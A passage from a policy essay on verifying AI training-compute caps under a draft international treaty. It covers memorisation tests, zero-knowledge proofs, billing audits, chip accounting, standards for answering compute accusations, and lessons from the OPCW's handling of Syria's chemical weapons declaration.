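Choi and colleagues also developed a test that needs no retraining. A language model briefly remembers what it has just read, so for a while it predicts that text unusually well. They measure the effect for a passage d as

$$M(d) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on } d$$

where loss is the model's prediction error. If the record is true, M is normally highest at the first checkpoint after the model read the passage, and then fades. If the developer invented the checkpoint or never used the passage, the peak is missing or in the wrong place. The effect appeared in GPT-2 and in the Pythia models they tried, which had up to a billion parameters, and was clearer in the larger ones.

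The checks can use as little as 1.3% of the compute of the original run. For the declared run, that would be about 9.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 26 hours on 256 H100s, so the inspectorate could test every segment before deciding which to re-run. Choi and colleagues warn that their methods are not provably robust. A more basic limitation in a compute dispute is that the test can look only for text the developer declared, whereas the accuser suspects that the developer also trained the model on text it didn't declare.

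### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust either side. It lets a developer show mathematically that it carried out a specific calculation correctly, without revealing the private numbers used. Anyone can check the proof, often within seconds. In principle, a developer could prove every step of its training while keeping its data, weights and method secret.

Producing the proof is far too slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of light fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for pretraining, the thousand H100s that could complete the declared run in three weeks would need nearly 58 years to prove it. Proving a random sample of steps would take far less time. However, the reported ratio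 may not apply to pretraining, which changes all of the weights, because light fine-tuning leaves most of them fixed.

Estimates of the overhead differ widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts it at roughly 500,000 times for running a model with 13 billion parameters, based on a proof that took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip. According to Xia and colleagues, that proof covered 2,048 tokens, which an A100 should process in under a second. An overhead of a few thousand times therefore seems more likely, but that is still far too much for a whole training run.

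*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to its finished weights, an auditor then chooses test text, and the developer proves the model's score on that text. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof doesn't show how much compute the training used, but it could help when a developer hasn't released its weights, because the accuser could have its test repeated on the real model without receiving a copy.

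### Bills and chip-hours

A bill from a cloud company is a much simpler kind of evidence. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose audits in which the company compiles its allocation logs and bills for each customer and works out the compute:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

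Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer used. Avellar and Grunewald designed the audits for American export controls and think governments could introduce them within about a year.

In the invented case, the declared run would have taken about 505,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Even at peak speed, the chips couldn't have performed more than 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. If the bill is complete, the accuser's central estimate of 3 × 10^24 FLOP can't be right. The developer can show this without disclosing anything about its method.

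The bill alone doesn't prove that the run stayed under the cap. At 30% utilisation the billed hours would yield 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, at 50% they would yield 9 × 10^23, and at 56% they would reach the cap. The auditor therefore needs measurements of the chips' utilisation. The bill may also be incomplete, since a developer can split its work between several cloud companies or use its own chips. Avellar and Grunewald also acknowledge that companies can falsify records.

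An honest audit may still give a higher figure than the declaration, because the rule of thumb counts only the operations that training requires, and chips often perform more. Many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and calculating them again for the backward pass. If they recalculate all of these results, each token takes about 8 FLOP per parameter instead of 6. The declared run then comes to 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the cap, and repeating 5% of it after crashes would put it over the limit.

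The draft treaty defines FLOP by "the number of mathematical operations done", which seems to include repeated calculations. But repeating a calculation doesn't make a model more capable, so it would be fairer to apply the cap to the total given by the formula and use the operations the chips performed to check for hidden training. The declaration has to follow whichever rule the agreement adopts.

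### Accounting for every chip

Neither a bill nor a verified chain rules out a secret run elsewhere. To rule one out, the developer also has to account for its other chips. Shavit's system is meant to show that no forbidden run took place, partly by proving which runs did take place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an approach in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, lets others verify it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

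A remote check of training records would start from the list of clusters that Article V of the draft treaty requires states to give the inspectorate. The list covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and includes the number, type and location of the chips. States must update it at least every 90 days.

The extra 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in the invented case would take about 1.6 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. A developer with 4,000 H100s has about 17.5 million hours available in six months, so it would have to account for at least 91% of them. To rule out a slight breach of the cap, it would have to account for about 99%. A developer with 100,000 chips would have to account for 99.6% to rule out the 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP excess. The method therefore suits small developers better than large ones, whose ordinary record-keeping errors could hide a whole training run. Checking the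 records also means re-running samples of unrelated work, some of which may belong to customers who never agreed to it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each future AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor could issue a signed statement that "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP", without revealing the exact number. Statements from a set of chips could also show that nobody had used those chips to train any model above the cap, which a training record can't show.

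Nobody has built a complete version of the system. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of the same study, estimate that chips with the system built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in advanced AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a version fitted to existing chips could be designed and tested in less than two years. H100s already have counters that track their operations, but Ansari considers them weak evidence when a developer is determined to cheat, because they were made for finding faults and are accessible through the chip's own control software. A receipt has to be created during training, so new hardware can't help a developer accused over a model trained before the hardware was installed.

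| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial re-running | The weights came from the declared run | Tested on small models | 5% to 25% of the run's compute |
| Tests of the training data | The model read the declared text in the declared order | Tested on models of up to a billion parameters | From 1.3% of the run's compute |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The developer performed each step as declared | Works for light fine-tuning | About 1,000 times the computing time |
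| Cloud billing audit | An upper limit on the compute from those chips | About a year | Mostly auditors' time |
| Accounting for every chip | Too few chip-hours remain for a secret run | Needs registers and verified logs | Grows with the number of chips |
| Receipts from chips | Total training compute | Years away for new chips | A rough target of 1% to 5% on top of hardware costs |

### Showing the record without giving it away

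The methods closest to usable require someone to handle the developer's secrets. Choi and colleagues assume that the checker may see the data and weights and will keep them safe. MIRI's *Summary* of the *Mechanisms* report notes that the contents of training runs may be sensitive, so it helps to have checks that don't expose code, weights or data. Until such checks exist for large models, the inspectorate has to rely mainly on physical security and on limiting what leaves the room.

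The examination could take place in a closed room at the neutral cluster, under the same conditions as the small-scale check of a training method. The developer would bring its files on encrypted drives and keep the key. Article IV already requires the inspectorate to log its access to training data and prevent copying. Afterwards, both sides would watch the staff erase or destroy every storage device that had held the files.

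Article X of the draft treaty requires both the inspected state and the state that requested a challenge inspection to approve the inspectors, and the inspectorate keeps lists of approved names. Those lists could also include machine-learning experts for clarifications. Both sides would have to agree on the experts in advance, because an argument over one name could use up a five-day deadline.

The requesting state doesn't need to see the training record. It only needs to know, for each segment, whether the repeated training matched the record within the agreed tolerance. Twenty such yes-or-no answers reveal almost nothing about how the model works. Both sides could read the comparison program beforehand, and the inspectorate could test it on a public model, using some genuine segments and some deliberately altered ones. If a segment fails, the developer should get one more attempt, since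 a wrong software version could make an honest segment fail.

This method can't settle every question. An expert may have to read passages from the data to find out whether it contains text from a teacher model. The expert could do so in the closed room and report only roughly how much of the sample seemed to come from another model.

Protected areas on AI chips may eventually replace some of these precautions. They can be set up to run only programs that both sides have approved and to hide the data even from the chip's owner. But Ansari reported in April 2026 that existing versions couldn't yet protect work spread over several chips. A single H100 would need about seven months to repeat one of the 100 segments, even if the model fitted in its memory.

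The neutral cluster may be the hardest thing to arrange. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computers "a tall order", because each government has to believe that the other hasn't tampered with them. One solution would be to buy ordinary chips in a third country, let each side pick some at random to take apart, and use the rest under joint guard. That would take months, so the inspectorate needs to have the cluster ready before anyone makes an accusation.

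## Judging the answer and deciding what happens next

Once the inspectorate has checked the developer's evidence, somebody has to decide whether the answer is good enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires an explanation and "information sufficient to answer the doubt or concern raised", but it doesn't define "sufficient", so Britain and Russia could each quote the standard against the other over Navalny. Members of an AI agreement should adopt a more precise test before anybody makes an accusation.

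### What makes an answer sufficient

A workable test would have four conditions:

- The answer is specific. It names the training runs, the token counts and any teacher or base model, so that it could turn out to be false.
- Somebody other than the developer can check it.
- It is large enough to cover the whole factor of 4.2.
- It agrees with what the state told the inspectorate before the dispute, or accounts for every difference.

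The size condition needs care because the estimate has a wide range. An explanation that accounts for a factor of only 1.4 would bring the declared figure of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP back inside the 95% range, and the responding state could then argue that the estimate no longer contradicts its declaration. But the central estimate would still be about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the cap.

Covering the full 4.2 doesn't prove compliance either. It lowers the central estimate to the declared figure, but with an error of a factor of three either way and the same flat prior as before, there is still a 27% chance that the true figure is above the cap. That chance is the same for any developer that declares 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and whose model performs exactly as expected. The inspectorate shouldn't ask more of the accused than of that developer, so an answer that covers the full 4.2 should be enough to dispose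 of the finding.

Here is how three invented answers would do:

| Condition | Bare denial | Efficiency gain of 2 | Full record that passes re-running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checkable | No | Yes, with small models | Yes |
| Large enough | No | No, a factor of 2.1 remains | Yes |
| Consistent with declarations | Yes, because it only repeats them | Yes, if the method is in the code on file | Yes, if it matches the code on file |

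In the bare denial, the government writes only that it has looked into the matter and is satisfied that the developer complied, which gives nobody anything to act on.

The efficiency claim is a good answer, but it explains only part of the excess. The developer attributes its efficiency to a new way of filtering training text, and a neutral team confirms a twofold gain that holds as models get larger. This raises the chance that the run stayed under the cap from 2.5% to about 23%, as a measurement correction of the same size would. The state should be credited with the factor of 2 and asked to explain the rest.

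Although the full record does not explain the 4.2, it covers all of it, which is enough to close the overtraining charge. The state still has to say whether other models generated any of the training text.

### Adding up partial explanations

Suppose the state with the efficiency gain of 2 comes back and shows that the accuser's tests also overstated the model's compute by a factor of 1.5. Together they explain a factor of 3 and leave 1.4. Whether that is close enough depends on how precisely the team measured each one. If both are known to within a factor of 1.4 either way, and the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the product is

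$$\exp\left(\sqrt{2} \times \ln 1.4\right) \approx 1.6$$

The true product could therefore be anywhere from about 1.9 to 4.8. That includes 4.2, so it would be reasonable to accept the answer.

A vaguer explanation has a wider range, though, which makes it easier to cover the discrepancy. If the team knew each factor only to within three times either way, the combined uncertainty would be a factor of 4.7, enough to include the 4.2 even if the state had explained nothing. The agreement should therefore limit how uncertain a factor can be and still count. A limit of 1.5 times either way seems about right for checks on small models.

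A developer can easily count the same gain twice by accident. Suppose it measures a gain of 2 from its text filter and also finds that the accuser's estimator overstates the training compute of recent models by a factor of 2.1. The product, 4.2, appears to explain the whole excess. But those recent models used similar filters, so part of the estimator's bias comes from the same gain. When the developer repeats the test on recent models trained on unfiltered text, the bias is only 1.4. The corrected total is 2.8, which leaves a factor of 1.5 unexplained.

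The inspectorate can guard against this by keeping a list of every factor and the comparison that produced it. Before adding a new factor, the inspectorate removes the effect of those already on the list.

### How far an answer should change minds

All the figures in this example are invented. Take 100 compute findings, of which 80 concern real violators and 20 concern honest developers, so the odds of a violation are 4 to 1. Each developer goes through a check that honest developers pass 90% of the time and violators pass 10% of the time. (Honest developers can fail because they have lost a file or loaded the wrong software version.)

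| Result | Violators | Honest developers | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Pass | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Failure | 72 | 2 | 97% |

The general rule is

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{violator})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{honest})}$$

For a pass, this gives odds of 4 × 0.1/0.9, or 0.44, which is a probability of 31%, down from 80%. Few governments would call the matter settled at that level. Passing another check with the same error rates would lower the probability to about 5% if the two checks are independent. They often won't be, since a violator that forged its record well enough to pass one re-running would probably pass another. A different kind of evidence, such as a cloud company's bills, would add more than a second re-running.

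The starting odds matter as much as the check. If the inspectorate sent requests by rule, about ten honest developers a year would receive one by mistake, so odds of 4 to 1 would mean that 40 violators a year also received one, which is a lot. If only five did, the odds would be 1 to 2, and the chance of a violation would be 5% after a passed check and 82% after a failed one. When violations are rare, a failed check justifies further investigation but does not by itself justify sanctions.

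A bare denial doesn't change the odds of a violation, because violators and honest developers would both issue one. The fraction in the rule is therefore 1.

Silence is harder to judge, because it counts against a developer only to the extent that violators choose it more often than honest developers with secrets do. If 60% of violators and 30% of honest developers would refuse to explain their training method, a refusal raises the chance of a violation from 80% to 89%. If the agreement offered a closed session with the inspectorate's experts, and only 5% of honest developers still refused while 60% of violators did, a refusal would raise the chance from 80% to 98%. An inspectorate that wants to draw conclusions from silence therefore has to give honest developers a safe way to explain themselves first.

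### Possible outcomes and who should decide them

| Outcome | When it fits | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The answer meets all four conditions | The inspectorate, unless the Council votes to keep the case open |
| Corrected declaration | The explanation holds, but the declared figure was wrong | The responding state submits it, the inspectorate checks it and the Council decides on any penalty |
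| Further questions | The answer is checkable but leaves a gap | The requesting state, through the inspectorate |
| Expert group | The two sides disagree about a technical point | The inspectorate |
| Inspection request | The answer fails, or somebody has evidence about a particular site | The requesting state asks and the Council votes |

Article IX has no step for declaring a clarification closed. The requesting state can stop asking, or it can keep calling the answer inadequate for as long as it likes. Under an AI agreement, the requesting state shouldn't make the final decision on whether the answer is adequate, because it may have political reasons never to accept one. It should be possible to reopen a closed clarification if new evidence turns up, but not because the requesting state has changed its mind about the old evidence.

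Under the Convention, the Council has to ask for an expert group. Letting the inspectorate appoint one itself would be quicker, since the experts only report facts.

Governments should decide how much remaining doubt to accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a finding from seismology, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. The Council of an AI agreement should set its own threshold in advance, for instance by deciding to close a case when the estimated chance of a violation is below 10%. The estimate would be rough, but a rough threshold is better than one that governments choose after they know who the accused is.

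### Twelve years of questions about Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international operation destroyed these, but OPCW inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration, and from 2014 they tried to get Bashar al-Assad's government to explain them. These questions were part of the OPCW's work of verifying a declaration, not an Article IX request from another state, but the OPCW likewise had to decide how long to keep questioning a government that had given an incomplete account.

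The OPCW kept questioning Syria for years. By late 2023 the two sides had reached their 25th round of consultations, which the UAE Mission to the UN welcomed as a way to make progress. Of the 26 issues raised since 2014, 7 had been settled by May 2026, according to *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the OPCW's 152nd monthly report on the subject. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

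The OPCW tried a deadline in July 2020, when its Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities and resolve every open issue. Syria did none of this. Nine months after the decision, the Conference suspended several of Syria's rights, but the issues stayed open.

Syria's case shows how a corrected declaration should work, although it took a change of government to get one. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors into sites and gave them boxes of records. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used at Ghouta, as UN News' *Syria* reports. The next month Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a nerve-agent ingredient, empty munitions and two storage sites. The Council restored the country's rights in July, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of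 42 bombs, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. Later inspections confirmed that the new inventories were accurate (Europa Press' *La ONU anuncia que Siria ha empezado a destruir armas químicas*).

The Syrian case is still open. The OPCW has information about more than 100 suspected locations beyond the 26 that Syria declared, and had visited just over 20 by May. Some evidence is permanently lost. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* quotes the foreign minister on records that Assad's government hid or destroyed. In addition, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area. In early November 2026 an OPCW team identified more equipment that was probably used to make or deliver chemical weapons, according to SANA's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*.

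The long process also gave Assad's defenders an argument. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that in September Russia accused the OPCW's staff of dragging the matter out for more than a decade. In June a Russian delegate had complained that the same staff were assigning blame for the new finds too quickly. The hidden bombs suggest that the inspectors were right to keep the case open and that Assad caused most of the delay.

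### A fixed end date and the right to inspect

An end date is useful if it forces a decision about access. If Syria's file had closed automatically on a set date, the OPCW would have certified a false declaration. When Syria missed the 90-day deadline it was given, the members had to start arguing about what to do, and the penalty they chose didn't get them any closer to the weapons.

Sixty days should be enough for a compute finding, and Article IX also allows a special session of the Conference at that point. The state would answer within ten days, and the inspectorate would report by day 15 on which conditions the answer met. That would leave ten days for one more round of questions and about a month for re-running and small-scale checks, if the neutral cluster is ready. By day 60 the Council would have to choose an outcome from the table other than further questions.

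If the Council hasn't chosen by day 60, an inspection would go ahead by default unless a majority voted to stop it. This would be better than closing the case, which would reward delay, or finding the developer guilty, which would punish one whose teacher model belongs to an uncooperative foreign company. Until day 60, the requesting state would need a majority to get an inspection, as in the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*. The inspectorate could grant one 30-day extension, and only for a delay that the responding state didn't cause.

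The strongest argument against any timetable is that it gives a violator time to move evidence. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* gives the example of Barzah, a research centre near Damascus. In January 2017 the OPCW gave Syria ten days' notice of its first inspection there. Syria postponed it, citing security, and inspectors arrived 38 days after the notice by Greengarden's count. They didn't see every area, and they reported nothing suspicious. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Barzah anyway. Greengarden thinks they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, which would at least have given Syria much less time to move things.

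So it has to be possible to request an inspection while the developer is still answering questions, as it is under the Convention. But inspecting too early means visiting more honest developers. In the invented example, inspectors who visited all 100 accused developers straight away would visit 20 honest ones. If they waited for the check and visited only the developers that failed it, they would make 74 visits, two of them to honest developers, but would miss eight violators. I expect most governments would accept that tradeoff when the model is finished, but not when somebody has reported that a developer is wiping its disks.

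### Empty answers, counter-requests and fishing for secrets

An accused government can also waste time by sending a great deal of paper while appearing to cooperate, as Russia did with its 235 pages on Navalny. Volume alone doesn't show whether a government is stalling, because Syria's new government has handed over more than 100,000 documents and seems to be cooperating sincerely. The inspectorate should check whether the state explains which document answers which question. If the state doesn't, the inspectorate should be able to return the answer within two days, and the original deadline should keep running.

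Counter-requests are harder to handle because some are fair, like Russia's request for the nerve agent's formula. A request for the accuser's tests and reference models belongs in the original case. A question about the accuser's own training runs should open a separate case with its own deadline, so that neither government can refuse to answer until the other does.

The accuser can abuse the procedure by asking for more information than it needs. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that better AI will let governments extract more from data they stored years earlier. A state that questioned three of a rival's models in a row could learn a lot by combining answers that each revealed little. The inspectorate should therefore reject any question that doesn't bear on the estimate and, before passing on an answer,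 consider what the accuser already knows from earlier cases.

An accuser can also keep raising the standard. Daley gives the example of opponents of a nuclear test ban, who objected that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. They treated this as reason enough to reject a ban because it was physically possible, although it would have been difficult to do in secret. Even after re-running confirms a developer's record, the developer will face the same kind of objection, since it could have trained another model elsewhere. The request should state what evidence would satisfy the accuser, and the accuser should need new evidence to ask for more.

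Under Article IX, the Council reviews whether a state that requested an inspection abused its right to do so and, if it did, considers whether that state should bear some of the cost. Clarification requests carry no equivalent penalty. An AI agreement could add one, as long as it punished only bad faith, such as relying on tests that the accuser knew were faulty. If states had to pay for honest mistakes, small states would stop requesting clarification. Paying would hardly matter to a rich state, so losing the right to question the same developer for a year would be a better deterrent.
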